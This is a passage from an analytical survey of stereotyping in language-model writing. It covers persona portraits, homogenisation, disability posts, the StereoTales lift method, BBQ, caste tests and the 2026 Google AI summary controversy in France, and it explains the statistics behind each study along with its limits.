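| kora (a West African harp) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| resilience | 40 | 5 | 20 | 3.68 |

For "resilience", a₁ is 60 and a₂ is 25. The difference in log-odds is about 0.876 and the estimated chance variation is √(1/60 + 1/25) ≈ 0.238, so z ≈ 3.68. Ranking words by the difference in raw counts would have put "the" first, with 40 extra uses, and ranking them by the ratio would have put "kora" first, because its ratio is infinite.

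The 1.96 threshold is lenient when a researcher tests thousands of words, since up to one word in 40 could pass by chance. The formula also treats every use of a word as independent, although a portrait that contains "resilience" once is likely to contain it again. The published lists are less vulnerable to these problems because they mostly show the words with the highest scores.

As a check, Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise each group's portraits after removing explicit identity labels. Average accuracy was 96% on GPT-4's portraits and 92% on GPT-3.5's. These figures are less impressive if each classifier answered yes or no for one group, because always answering no would be right 93% of the time for a group that makes up one fifteenth of the portraits. However, the classifiers relied on many of the same words that the log-odds method found.

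### Portraits by models and by people

People also stereotype when asked to imagine belonging to another group. In a 2022 study by Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea, White and Black Americans described themselves, first as they were and then as if they were of the other race. White participants' descriptions of imagined Black selves contained the most stereotypes.

Cheng and colleagues gave the models the same prompts and counted words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and White Americans. These words made up a higher percentage of the models' portraits than of those written by people. I don't find this count very informative, because the Black list includes "tall" and "athletic", and GPT-3.5 used words from that list more often for White people than for Black people. The models also never used 11 of the listed words, including "lazy", "violent" and "criminal", while people used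 a wider range of the listed words.

Distinctive words in portraits of Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped", and those in portraits of Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous". Portraits of Middle Eastern people often mentioned religion and headscarves. "Culture", "heritage" and "proud" distinguished portraits of several groups from those of White people. The distinctive words in portraits of White people were mostly plain descriptions of appearance, such as "blonde" and "freckles".

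Some of the writing openly exoticises groups, presenting them as colourful and strange. One GPT-4 portrait of a nonbinary Middle Eastern person compares the character's hair to "the swirling sands of the desert" and their eyeliner to that of Egyptian royalty. By contrast, GPT-4's portrait of a White man describes him as pale and careful with his sunscreen.

Two later studies found similar themes in newer models. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, applied the method to five models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. The table shows some of the distinctive words from each study.

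| Group | *Marked Personas* | Lutz and colleagues | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | strength, resilience, crown | strength, resilience, ancestors | resilience, uplift, jazz |
| Asian | petite, delicate, heritage | petite, martial, heritage | immigrant, kimchi, heritage |
| Latino | vibrant, passionate, dancing | vibrant, proud, salsa | abuela, salsa, roots |
| White | blonde, blue, freckles | blonde, yoga, beer | hiking, midwest, town |

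In portraits of marginalised groups, words like "heritage" and "ancestors" make ethnicity the subject. Portraits of white people also contain clichés, such as beer and yoga, but these are about hobbies and tastes.

### How praise can stereotype

Calling one person resilient is a compliment, but if a model regularly uses the word for Black women and rarely for White men, the pattern implies that hardship is normal for Black women and that coping with it is their job. *Marked Personas* found the same theme in stories, where phrases such as "worked hard" were more common for characters from marked groups, especially women of colour. "Petite" and "delicate" also sound pleasant, but they fit an old image of Asian women as submissive and sexually available.

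A word chosen to contradict a stereotype can still draw attention to it. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect speakers to mention only what is relevant. In GPT-3.5's portraits, "independent" was a distinctive word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. A reader may infer that independence is unusual in a woman, since it isn't mentioned in the portraits of men. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias produced these words, but the company hadn't published enough about its methods for them to check.

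Sentiment scores don't detect this kind of stereotyping. VADER, a widely used tool, rates a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) based mainly on the words in it. GPT-4's portraits averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93, and none of the main distinctive words was negative. Toxicity scores, which estimate how rude or hateful a text is, also miss the stereotyping because the portraits contain no insults. Both kinds of score measure one text at a time, so they miss harms like this one, which lie in the pattern across many texts.

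People who rate a model's replies during training could miss it for the same reasons. In a rating guide that OpenAI published in 2022, the closest item was whether a reply "denigrates a protected class", and a portrait of a strong, proud Black woman doesn't do that.

### Accurate words and chosen words

Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that not every distinctive word is a stereotype. Many Black women do have coily hair, and many people are proud of their heritage and say so. As with names, ignoring identity altogether could make the dominant group the default.

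Users disagree about how a chatbot should portray race. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, interviewed 12 Americans who use companion chatbots and had them try two versions of a chatbot. One version played the race the user had selected and brought it up in conversation, with lines such as "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries." The other was instructed to have no race. One participant called the first version's references to race forced, but also complained that the second made no attempt at cultural alignment. Most participants preferred the second version, and some thought it played their selected race better than the first did.

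Researchers can test this objection by checking what members of a group write about themselves. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked 126 Americans six questions about their character, values and daily lives, then had the three models answer the same questions while posing as people with matching demographics. Each model did this at four levels of demographic detail per person, producing 1,512 personas. The people's most characteristic words were much the same across ethnic groups ("people", "work", "like" and "family"). The models' most characteristic words for minority groups included "heritage", "resilience" and "vibrant". These words still appeared when the prompt also specified an age, occupation and relationship status, which gave the model other things to write about.

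This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the survey questions did not mention race, while the models' prompts opened with a description such as "a 32-year-old Black woman". A person given that description might assume that race was the point of the exercise, as the participants in the 2022 study may have done. The gap therefore partly reflects the wording of the prompts.

People's own descriptions also differed somewhat by group, sometimes in stereotypical ways. The words that distinguished Asian participants' answers included "math" and "anime", and those that distinguished Hispanic participants' answers included "god" and "lord". With only 26 Asian and 21 Hispanic participants, a few participants could have put a word on the list. Still, a word can be a stereotype and also one that real people choose, so it is more useful to ask whether a model uses the word much more often than they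 do. This appears to be the case for "heritage" and "resilience".

Lutz and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that models shouldn't write different self-descriptions for different groups based on race or gender alone, because there is little evidence that real people's self-descriptions can be told apart that way. This seems right when a prompt gives no other information, since any cultural detail would be a guess.

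The wording of the prompt also mattered. Models used fewer distinctive words when the prompt gave a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" instead of "a Hispanic woman", or presented the identity as an answer in an interview. Every prompt was in English, but when the prompt stated the ethnic group, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other group. This almost never happened when the prompt used a person's name instead.

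Some of the improvement may mean only that the model didn't link a name to the group it was meant to suggest. For example, one model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. Because this portrait describes a Frenchman, it doesn't show whether the model stereotypes Black Americans.

### Groups whose members all sound alike

A model can also stereotype a group by portraying its members as too similar, whatever words it uses. Psychologists have found that people tend to see members of less powerful groups as more alike than members of powerful ones. In *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested whether ChatGPT's writing shows the same pattern, which researchers call homogenisation.

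In one study, GPT-3.5 wrote 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. The texts came in 13 formats, including biographies, funny stories and horror stories. The model wrote 500 texts for each of the eight groups in each format, about 52,000 in total.

To measure similarity, the researchers used BERT, an older language model, to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, a and b:

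cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0. Five hundred texts form 124,750 pairs, and there were almost 13 million pairs across all groups and formats.

Texts about each of the three minority groups were more alike than texts about White Americans. The table gives the size of each difference, measured in standard deviations. If the similarity scores roughly follow bell curves, each difference can be converted into the chance that a random pair of texts about the group is more alike than a random pair about White Americans. That chance would be 50% if there were no difference.

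| Group | Difference from White Americans | Chance of a more similar pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| African American | 0.33 | 59% |
| Asian American | 0.31 | 59% |
| Hispanic American | 0.18 | 55% |

The effect is modest, and a reader comparing a few texts wouldn't notice it. The difference between women and men was much smaller, at 0.037 standard deviations, and came mainly from Hispanic Americans.

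Lee and colleagues report extremely small margins of error, but these are misleading because the 13 million comparisons aren't independent, with each text appearing in 499 pairs. The ethnic differences reappeared with six other ways of computing the embeddings, which is a better reason to trust the result.

All seven measures still rely on cosine similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) warns that nobody has shown, at the scale of current studies, that cosine similarity matches what people mean by similar ideas. In some embeddings, a few dimensions dominate the score. Texts could also score as more alike just because they repeat the same ethnic terms. These problems make the size of the effect hard to interpret, but they don't obviously explain why White Americans would come out as the most varied group.

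The 2026 comparison with real people's answers, by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, found the same pattern and a larger gap. When the prompt gave only a race, the diversity score was 1.68 for White personas, 1.39 for Black, 1.19 for Hispanic, 1.11 for Asian and 1.10 for Native American ones. Real people scored between 1.86 and 1.97 in every group, so even the White personas were less varied than real people. These scores are too high for the formula in the paper. It averages one minus the cosine similarity, which can barely exceed 1 for a large set of texts. The scores may be on a doubled scale, which wouldn't affect the ranking.

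### Disabled people's posts and the models' versions

The most detailed recent comparison with real people concerns disability. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) starts from 1,250 Reddit posts by people who said they were disabled, taken from forums on disability in general, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy and depression. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral) wrote 1,080 posts as people with these conditions. The prompts asked each model to introduce itself on social media and share, for example, its experiences or the day's thoughts.

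VADER classified between 96.4% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive, and 53.1% of the real Reddit posts as negative. The models' most distinctive words, measured by weighted log-odds, included "community", "journey", "grateful" and "proud", while the Reddit users' included "job", "pain", "doctor" and "money".

Many of the models' posts also follow the same plot, from challenge to growth to acceptance. A Gemini post about autism mentions painful noise and exhausting social events, then continues, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents". A real post from the autism forum describes being constantly close to a meltdown and ends with no lesson. Disability activists use the term "inspiration porn" for portrayals that present disabled people mainly as inspiration for everyone else.

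Part of the contrast comes from the setting. People often go to a Reddit forum because something has gone wrong, whereas the models had to introduce themselves, which calls for a friendlier tone. Bombieri and colleagues didn't collect Reddit posts by people without disabilities, so it's unclear how much of the negativity is typical of Reddit, or how positive a realistic post should be.

The results for depression are harder to dismiss. A classifier found signs of depression in almost half of the real posts and in none of GPT-4o mini's, including those it wrote as a person with depression. The classifier may have missed some cases. It flagged only one of Mixtral's posts, although Mixtral could write about struggling to get out of bed and feeling hopeless. But the post that describes this soon moves on to "the incredible resilience and strength that exists within the human spirit".

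The models also wrote posts as "a person", with no disability mentioned. Those posts more often featured careers, hobbies, food and travel. The disability posts were still overwhelmingly positive, but contained more words associated with sadness. The models are therefore less likely to describe a blind person who goes to work and then out to dinner, even though blindness doesn't prevent either.

Disabled people, like members of an ethnic group, may disagree about how they are portrayed. Bombieri and colleagues note that one disabled person might enjoy being an example of resilience while another finds it disrespectful. If a language model portrays disabled people this way by default, individuals can't choose whether that story is told about them.

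### When the portrait isn't flattering

Recent models don't always portray marginalised groups too favourably. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) examines how models simulate people's emotional reactions to news headlines. Of 84 statistically significant differences between Black and White personas, 82 gave the Black persona the more negative reaction. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded headlines about race, immigration and policing, so it wasn't just a plausible response to upsetting news about racism.

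Models can also attribute less flattering traits to a group when they answer questionnaires as its members. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B answer two psychological questionnaires as people of different races. One measures submissiveness with statements such as "I agree that I am wrong, even though I know I'm not." On this questionnaire, all three models scored 5 to 12 points higher when answering as Asian men than as White men, on a scale from 16 to 80.

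The models differed more on aggression, which the other questionnaire measures on a scale from 29 to 145. In Ministral, Black men scored 21 points higher than White men, Hispanic men 25 and Indigenous men 33, mainly because Ministral's White personas scored unusually low for aggression. Averaged over gender, income and age, they scored 76, compared with 94 and 97 in the other two models, while all three models gave Indigenous personas similar scores. GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference between White men and Black, Hispanic or Indigenous men, but it did score people with lower incomes 13 points higher than those with middle incomes.

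## Stereotypes in free writing that standard tests miss

Portraits and questionnaires like these name a group in the prompt, as do most well-known bias tests, which ask questions with a right answer. Models from early 2026 answer nearly all of those questions correctly, but they still use stereotypes when they have to invent the rest of a character.

### What BBQ measures

BBQ, short for Bias Benchmark for QA, is a set of multiple-choice reading questions that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Here is an invented item in the same format:

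> Maria and Sarah both handed in their essays late. Which of them has trouble with English?
> (a) Maria, (b) Sarah, (c) Can't be determined

The text doesn't contain the answer, so (c) is right, and a model that picks Maria is relying on a stereotype. Another version of the item adds a sentence such as "Sarah moved here from Norway last month and is still learning English, while Maria edits the school newspaper." Now the right answer is Sarah. This version identifies models that always choose (c) and models that still pick Maria when the text contradicts the stereotype.

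*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, scores 99.7% on BBQ. This is good evidence that the model recognises when a question invites it to use a stereotype and declines, but little evidence of what it writes when nobody asks such a question. A BBQ item mentions two people and a loaded trait, and offers a cautious answer. A request for a story about a banker has none of these features, so the model has to invent the details itself.

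Stories also have no wrong answers. A stereotype in them is a distributional harm, meaning that it shows only across many stories, for example if a model makes bankers Jewish far more often than nurses or teachers.

### One attribute fixed, 18 left free

Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, which sells AI testing. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model then wrote about 200 words and could choose the character's other 18 attributes or leave them out.

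The 19 attributes have 79 possible values in total, which gives 79 × 36 = 2,844 prompts per language. Each model received each prompt once, which produced 2,844 prompts × 10 languages × 23 models = 654,120 stories. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand into French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese.

Three language models then read every story and filled in a profile of the main character. This avoids the problems of name lists, but the models may themselves rely on stereotypes when they read a story. For example, a model could record a banker called Goldberg as Jewish when the text never mentions religion. The researchers checked profiles by hand in English and French and found few invented entries, but they acknowledge that profiles in the other languages may contain more.

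The attributes include religion, immigration status and region of origin, but not race or ethnicity. A Black American and a White American both count as North American. The study can therefore detect stereotypes about Jews or about people from sub-Saharan Africa, but not about Black Americans. It also profiles only one character per story, so it can't show who gets the weaker role.

### Lift

To find stereotypes, Le Jeune and colleagues calculate the lift of each combination, where a is the value in the prompt and b is the value the model added:

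lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

In an invented example, a model writes 360 stories for each of ten professions. Of the 3,600 main characters, 70 are Jewish, and 40 of those 70 work in finance. The lift from finance to Jewish is (40/360) / (70/3,600) ≈ 5.7, so main characters in finance are about 5.7 times as likely to be Jewish as main characters overall.

Lift doesn't show how common a combination is. A lift of 5.7 could mean that 57% of bankers have an attribute, compared with 10% of all characters, or that 0.57% do, compared with 0.1%. Lift can also be very large by chance when the attribute is rare. The highest lift among the harmful associations on Giskard's website is 116.7, for a link between being a child and being asexual that appeared in only one model.

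A high lift can arise by chance, so the researchers check for this in two stages. They first test pairs of whole attributes, such as profession and religion, with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a table at least as lopsided as the observed one would appear if someone shuffled the religions randomly among the stories. They keep pairs with at least a medium-sized relationship, measured by Cramér's V, the 0-to-1 scale that Zhong and colleagues used for invented authors. Then they test each combination of values, such as finance and Jewish, and keep those that are significant and have a lift of at least 2. Because they run a huge number of tests, they adjust the thresholds so that, on average, at most about 5% of the findings should be false alarms.

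Because the method requires a lift of at least 2, it can't detect associations with an attribute that more than half of all characters share. Lift can't exceed 1/P(b), which is below 2 for any such attribute. Le Jeune and colleagues report on Giskard's website that about 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women. If that share also holds in the stories about jobs, the lift for "woman" can't exceed 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7, and the method would miss the association even if the model made every secretary a woman. For the same reason, StereoTales is a poor way to measure how strongly models favour a majority identity.

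### What the models wrote

The researchers found 784 associations by pooling all languages and 1,469 by testing each language separately. Many appeared in both analyses, so the total is 1,580 distinct associations. The table shows some of the pooled associations that the study counts as harmful.

| Fixed in the prompt | Added by the model | Models (of 23) | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 23 | 2.9 |
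| From South or Central America | Basic education | 14 | 2.4 |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 | 3.5 |
| Jewish | Works in business, finance or law | 9 | 2.4 |
| Low income | Immigrant | 6 | 2.1 |
| Works in science or technology | From southern Asia | 4 | 2.5 |
| Low income | From sub-Saharan Africa | 3 | 2.3 |

The two rows that link finance with Jewish characters have very different lifts because they come from different prompts. In one, the user asks for someone who works in finance and the model makes that person Jewish. In the other, the user asks for a Jewish person and the model gives that person a job in finance.

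A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Chinese, European and American companies made these models, so the cause is unlikely to be one developer's mistake.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models that people rate more highly in head-to-head comparisons had slightly higher counts of harmful associations, though the correlation was weak. This doesn't necessarily mean they are more prejudiced. The method counts how many different associations pass its tests, and associations pass more easily when a model makes the same choice every time than when it varies, so mode collapse could raise a model's count.

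### Who decided what was harmful

Le Jeune and colleagues paid 247 people in the UK to judge which associations were harmful, because they didn't want to decide this themselves. Each person read 50 one-sentence summaries, such as "when income level is low, education level is basic more often", and rated from 1 to 5 whether the association reinforces a harmful stereotype. They answered separately whether it is common in real life. An association counts as harmful if its median rating is at least 4.

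By this rule, 118 of the 784 pooled associations (15%) are harmful. MiniMax M2.5 produced the fewest (20) and Gemini 3 Flash the most (45). Each model also produced around 200 harmless ones, such as a link between farming and living in the countryside.

This rule isn't very strict with about eight raters per association, although the researchers call it conservative. If three people answer 1 and five answer 4, the median is 4 but the mean is only 2.9. The link from living in the countryside to being retired also has a mean of 2.9 and counts as harmful, as does the link from heterosexual to politically centrist, with a mean of 3.0. The totals of 20 to 45 therefore include both an old antisemitic idea about money and associations that few people would complain about.

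The raters all live in one country and 89.9% of them are White, but they judged associations from stories in ten languages. Someone in Leeds may not notice what is insulting about a character in a Hindi story. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that a worldwide panel would have disagreed so much that the ratings would be hard to use, and that their counts are best read as lower bounds, especially outside English. But people may disagree about a stereotype because it targets some of them and not others, and averaging ratings from a uniform panel hides that. The counts also aren't clearly lower bounds if some of the counted associations are trivial.

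Six of the seven authors work at Giskard, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion that standard tests miss serious problems. The stories, ratings and code are public, so another group could have people in India or Algeria rate the same associations. New ratings could considerably change the number of associations judged harmful, but they wouldn't change the finding that 12 of the models linked finance with Jewish characters.

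### Models as judges of their own stories

The researchers also gave the rating task to the 23 models. The models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the human raters' averages, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. Part of the disagreement must come from noise in the human ratings, since a different group of eight people would have given somewhat different answers.

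The models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful than people did, and gender stereotypes as more harmful. These differences are small, at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but models from every provider showed a similar pattern. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a main subject of fairness research, so developers may have trained models to be especially careful about it.

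All the models produced associations that they themselves rated as harmful. This is better evidence than the BBQ score that models can recognise stereotypes and still write them, because the ratings and the writing involve the same associations.

### Different stereotypes in different languages

About half of a given model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Harmless ones were more widespread. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations, including one about immigrants, and Spanish and Portuguese formed a weaker cluster. In English, the models portrayed immigrants from Latin America as poorly educated. The models linked living in the countryside to being illiterate almost only in languages associated with developing countries.

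The figure of one half probably exaggerates the differences between languages. In a single language, each value has only 36 stories per model, one-tenth of the pooled sample. In the invented finance example, 4 of the 36 characters in finance would be Jewish, compared with 7 of all 360 characters. The lift is still 5.7, and Fisher's test gives a probability of about 0.0024. If the table has 70 cells and this is its strongest result, the correction for multiple tests requires a probability below about 0.00015, so the association would count as absent.

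An association can seem local when it is only hard to detect. Suppose a stereotype is equally strong in all ten languages, but the test finds it only a quarter of the time in each language. Of the stereotypes like this that the test finds at all, about half would appear in only one or two languages, as Le Jeune and colleagues report. But chance can't easily explain why the associations cluster by region or why their content fits local prejudices.

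The researchers also tested whether models stereotype different groups in different languages. For each language, they listed default identities and protected minorities, then compared how many harmful associations models produced about each group in that language and in others. Where the differences were significant, models mostly produced fewer harmful associations about the default groups and more about the protected ones. A user who writes in French may therefore get more stereotypes about minorities in French-speaking societies than someone making the same request in Chinese.

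Christians were the main exception. Models produced more harmful associations about them in the seven languages where Christianity is the default. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that in English, models associate "Christian" with a working-class immigrant from Latin America. Markedness may be a simpler explanation. English speakers rarely mention that someone is Christian unless it matters to the story, so a prompt that mentions it may lead models to describe a narrower kind of Christian. A similar effect may explain why Llama 2 often refused prompts about "a white Christian".

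### The same model on different tasks

A model's apparent bias can also change with the kind of question. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work for the AI testing company Enkrypt AI, gave seven models seven tasks about the same groups, using about 45,000 prompts. Some tasks asked openly for a choice, such as whether a Brahmin or a Chamar (a Dalit caste) should lead a temple committee. Others were indirect, such as asking which of four caste or tribal groups best fills the blank in "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred".

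The main measure is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The study also records how often each model refused.

Kumar and colleagues' figures only partly support the conclusion in their abstract that models avoid stereotypes when a test is obvious and reproduce them when it isn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits that pattern on one obvious task, judging which of two situations is more plausible, where it scored only 0.156. GPT-5.4-mini does the opposite. When asked openly to choose between groups, it refused 22.9% of the time but picked the stereotypical option in every case it answered, for a score of 1.00. On sentence completion, one of the less obvious tasks, it refused 1.6% of the time and scored 0.574.

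Counting refusals as unstereotyped answers doesn't reverse the result. By that count, GPT-5.4-mini made the stereotypical choice in about 77% of the open decisions (0.771 × 1.00) and 56% of the sentence completions (0.984 × 0.574). The study is good evidence that one kind of test can't represent the others, but it doesn't show that hidden tests always reveal more bias.

A stereotyped answer to some items may also reflect knowledge of history rather than bias. The sentence about the "pure and sacred" person describes how others saw that person, and the caste system did rank Brahmins as pure, so a historian could fill in "Brahmin" without agreeing with the ranking. BBQ avoids this problem by letting the model answer that the text doesn't give enough information.

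The comparison between praise and insults is more convincing. When filling blanks, models refused 8.7% of prompts that would attach a negative description to a caste and only 1.0% of those with a positive one. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. This tendency to accept positive descriptions more often resembles the praise in model-written portraits. A model that calls one group pure but avoids calling another "polluted" still preserves much of the hierarchy. The models also still answered most of the negative prompts, and when they answered, they nearly always chose the group that the stereotype predicts.

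Kumar and colleagues also compare types of bias. Caste, for which they count one published benchmark, had an average score of 0.727, compared with 0.606 for race, which has seven. They suggest the difference arises because developers fix what existing tests measure. The evidence for this is thin, though the explanation seems plausible and would fit the models' extra caution about gender in StereoTales. Gender, which has eight benchmarks, scored 0.654, almost the same as geography, which has one. Across all nine types of bias, the correlation between the number of benchmarks and the score is about −0.54. With so few points, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in seven.

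### Stereotypes in a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and stereotypes could affect those steps even when the answer looks fine. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) tested for this by adapting the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words and names or faces as fast as they can. People are typically slower when the sorting rule goes against a common association, for example when Black faces and pleasant words share a response key.

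Models don't have comparable reaction times, so Lee and Lai counted the tokens a model used for reasoning. In one version, the prompt lists male and female names, with instructions to always assign men to "career" and women to "family", or the other way round. The model then has to assign "Steve" to one of the two. In their example, the model used 64 reasoning tokens to assign Steve to career and 192 to assign him to family.

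Lee and Lai ran ten such tests on five models, with 12,920 requests per model. Three of the tests paired names typical of White or Black Americans with pleasant or unpleasant words, and one of these used names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study. In most tests, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B used significantly more tokens when the instruction went against the usual association. On race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the instruction matched the association, which Lee and Lai attribute to safety training that makes it cautious with stereotyped instructions.

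The Claude result also shows why the token count is hard to interpret. A model may write more because an association is unfamiliar, or because it is checking whether the instruction is acceptable. Either way, the prompt specifies the correct answer, so the test doesn't show that readers would see more stereotyped text.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on reduced implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied widely between models and topics. This is compatible with Lee and Lai's results, since a model could need more steps to reach a less stereotyped answer. But reasoning doesn't always help, as Grok-4.1 averaged above 0.82 both with and without it in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

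### Google's summaries in France

On 23 August 2026, such differences reached the public in France when the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two French-language Google searches. For "I am alone with an Italian", Google's AI summary recommended that she enjoy Italian charm while listening to her intuition. For "I am alone with an Algerian", it gave her the numbers for the police and the emergency text service in case she felt in danger. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) describes how accusations of racism then spread through the French media.

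Adil (2026) reports in *« Je suis seule avec un Algérien »* that when other people varied the prompt, the answers changed with nationality, religion, skin colour and even first name. The newspaper Charente Libre tested Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of its search engine. According to *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026), for a Moroccan it gave the police number and a helpline for women facing violence. For a Spaniard, it offered a Spanish phrase for suggesting a coffee or a beer. It warned a woman alone with a Nigerian not to share her bank details, but told one with a Salvadoran that this was an excellent chance to learn about another culture and perhaps talk about volcanoes.

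The French technology outlet Next tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude to check whether the problem was limited to Google (Saliou, 2026, *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*). All three favoured the Western nationalities in the test over several African ones, to varying degrees. They also treated "gitans", a French term for Roma people, as dangerous from the start. BBQ-style tests would probably miss this because the bias is in the difference between the replies, each of which can be defended as sensible safety advice.

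Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, tried about 45 nationalities in Italian. Google gave an identical warning for Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian and Albanian men, but none for Indian or Chinese men, although a user had found warnings for both in English. Albanians are one of the largest immigrant groups in Italy, so these results fit the idea that the targets change with the language.

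But Google also warned Italian users about "a white person" and "a Christian", and not about "a Black person" or "a Muslim". Some people on social media used similar results to dispute the accusation of racism. Naming a default identity may have made it seem significant, as in StereoTales. The result for Muslims varied. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes screenshots in which the English query led to advice to leave or call 911.

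These reports mostly show individual replies, not how often each reply appears, and AI summaries can change from one day to the next. The reports establish that the problem occurred in several products and languages, but not how the products compare. Google said it had fixed the issue, but Capoccia still found discriminatory answers on 26 and 27 August.

### What developers test and what practitioners need

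The BBQ score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from its system card, the report on testing and safety that Anthropic publishes with a model. OpenAI's equivalent report for GPT-5.6 includes a test of whether a user's name changes the replies. Both tests are useful, but neither measures which identities a model gives to the characters it invents. A model could pass both and still link finance with Jewish characters or repeatedly make Maria the struggling student. Developers may run broader tests without publishing them, though the Google case suggests that any such tests at Google missed a very simple comparison.

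Having a model check its own stories would take few resources, but Le Jeune and colleagues consider it a fragile solution. Education, employment and income were among the attributes with the most harmful associations and the most underestimated harm. Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers report results separately for each kind of task and test for both positive and negative stereotypes.

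More tests won't help much if the people responsible for a product can't use them. For a 2025 study, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models about what they need to measure representational harms. The practitioners often couldn't use the tests researchers had published, either because the tests didn't measure what they needed to know or because of practical or institutional obstacles.

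StereoTales has some of the same limitations. Its data and code are free, but a company that writes reading exercises for French schools couldn't tell from the 45 or 20 harmful associations in StereoTales whether its own exercises have a problem. To find out, it would need to run its own prompts many times in French and ask people from the groups that appear in the exercises to judge the results.

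## Where the patterns come from

These patterns are harder to explain than to measure because most developers don't publish their training data. Researchers mostly rely on the few models whose data are open, on comparisons of a model before and after post-training, and on experiments in which they plant a bias and check whether the model picks it up.

### Training text

Models learn from text that mentions some groups more often than others. Meta counted identity words in the pre-training data for *Llama 2* (2023) and found that "he" was more common than "she" and that the words for nationalities, races and religions skewed Western.

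Other research examines what the text associates with each group. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) used word embeddings, which represent each word based on the words that appear near it. Their main embeddings came from 840 billion words of English web text. They checked whether each of 100 traits, such as "friendly" and "greedy", was closer to words for White or Black people, for men or women, and for rich or poor people. Of these traits, 59% were associated with White men, 30% with White women, 6% with Black men and 5% with Black women.

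The paper calls these percentages "frequency", but they count traits, not mentions of people. A trait counts fully towards White men's share even if it is only slightly closer to the words for them. The result therefore shows only that web text associates powerful groups with more traits.

Powerful groups were also associated with more flattering traits. After an adjustment that gave each group a similar number of traits, 78% of the traits for rich White people were positive, compared with 21% for poor Black people. Class mattered much more than race here, since the figure was 69% for rich Black people and 26% for poor White people.

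The racial gap in the number of traits appeared in all six versions of the analysis, with White people getting 64% to 91% of the traits. White men's lead was less robust, as White women had the most traits in the three versions based on BERT.

The content of the stereotypes most plausibly comes from training text. This would explain why models from many companies link finance with Jewish characters, and why the groups targeted change with the language. But a group's frequency in the text may not predict how biased a model is about it. *ROBBIE* (2023) compared how unevenly identity words appear in several training datasets with the measured bias of two older chatbots, and found no strong relation. The comparison had only four data points (gender, race, religion and age), so it could easily have missed a relation.

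### How sharpening enlarges a lead

If a model reproduced its training text faithfully, a group that made up 60% of the characters in that text would make up about 60% of the characters in the model's stories. Several of the measured patterns are far more lopsided than any plausible source text. A low sampling temperature can produce this result because it raises every probability to a power greater than one and then rescales. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities, and temperature 0.25 raises them to the fourth power.

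Suppose three groups start with 60%, 30% and 10%. Their squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each by 0.46 gives the second row of the table.

| Temperature | Power | First group | Second group | Third group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |

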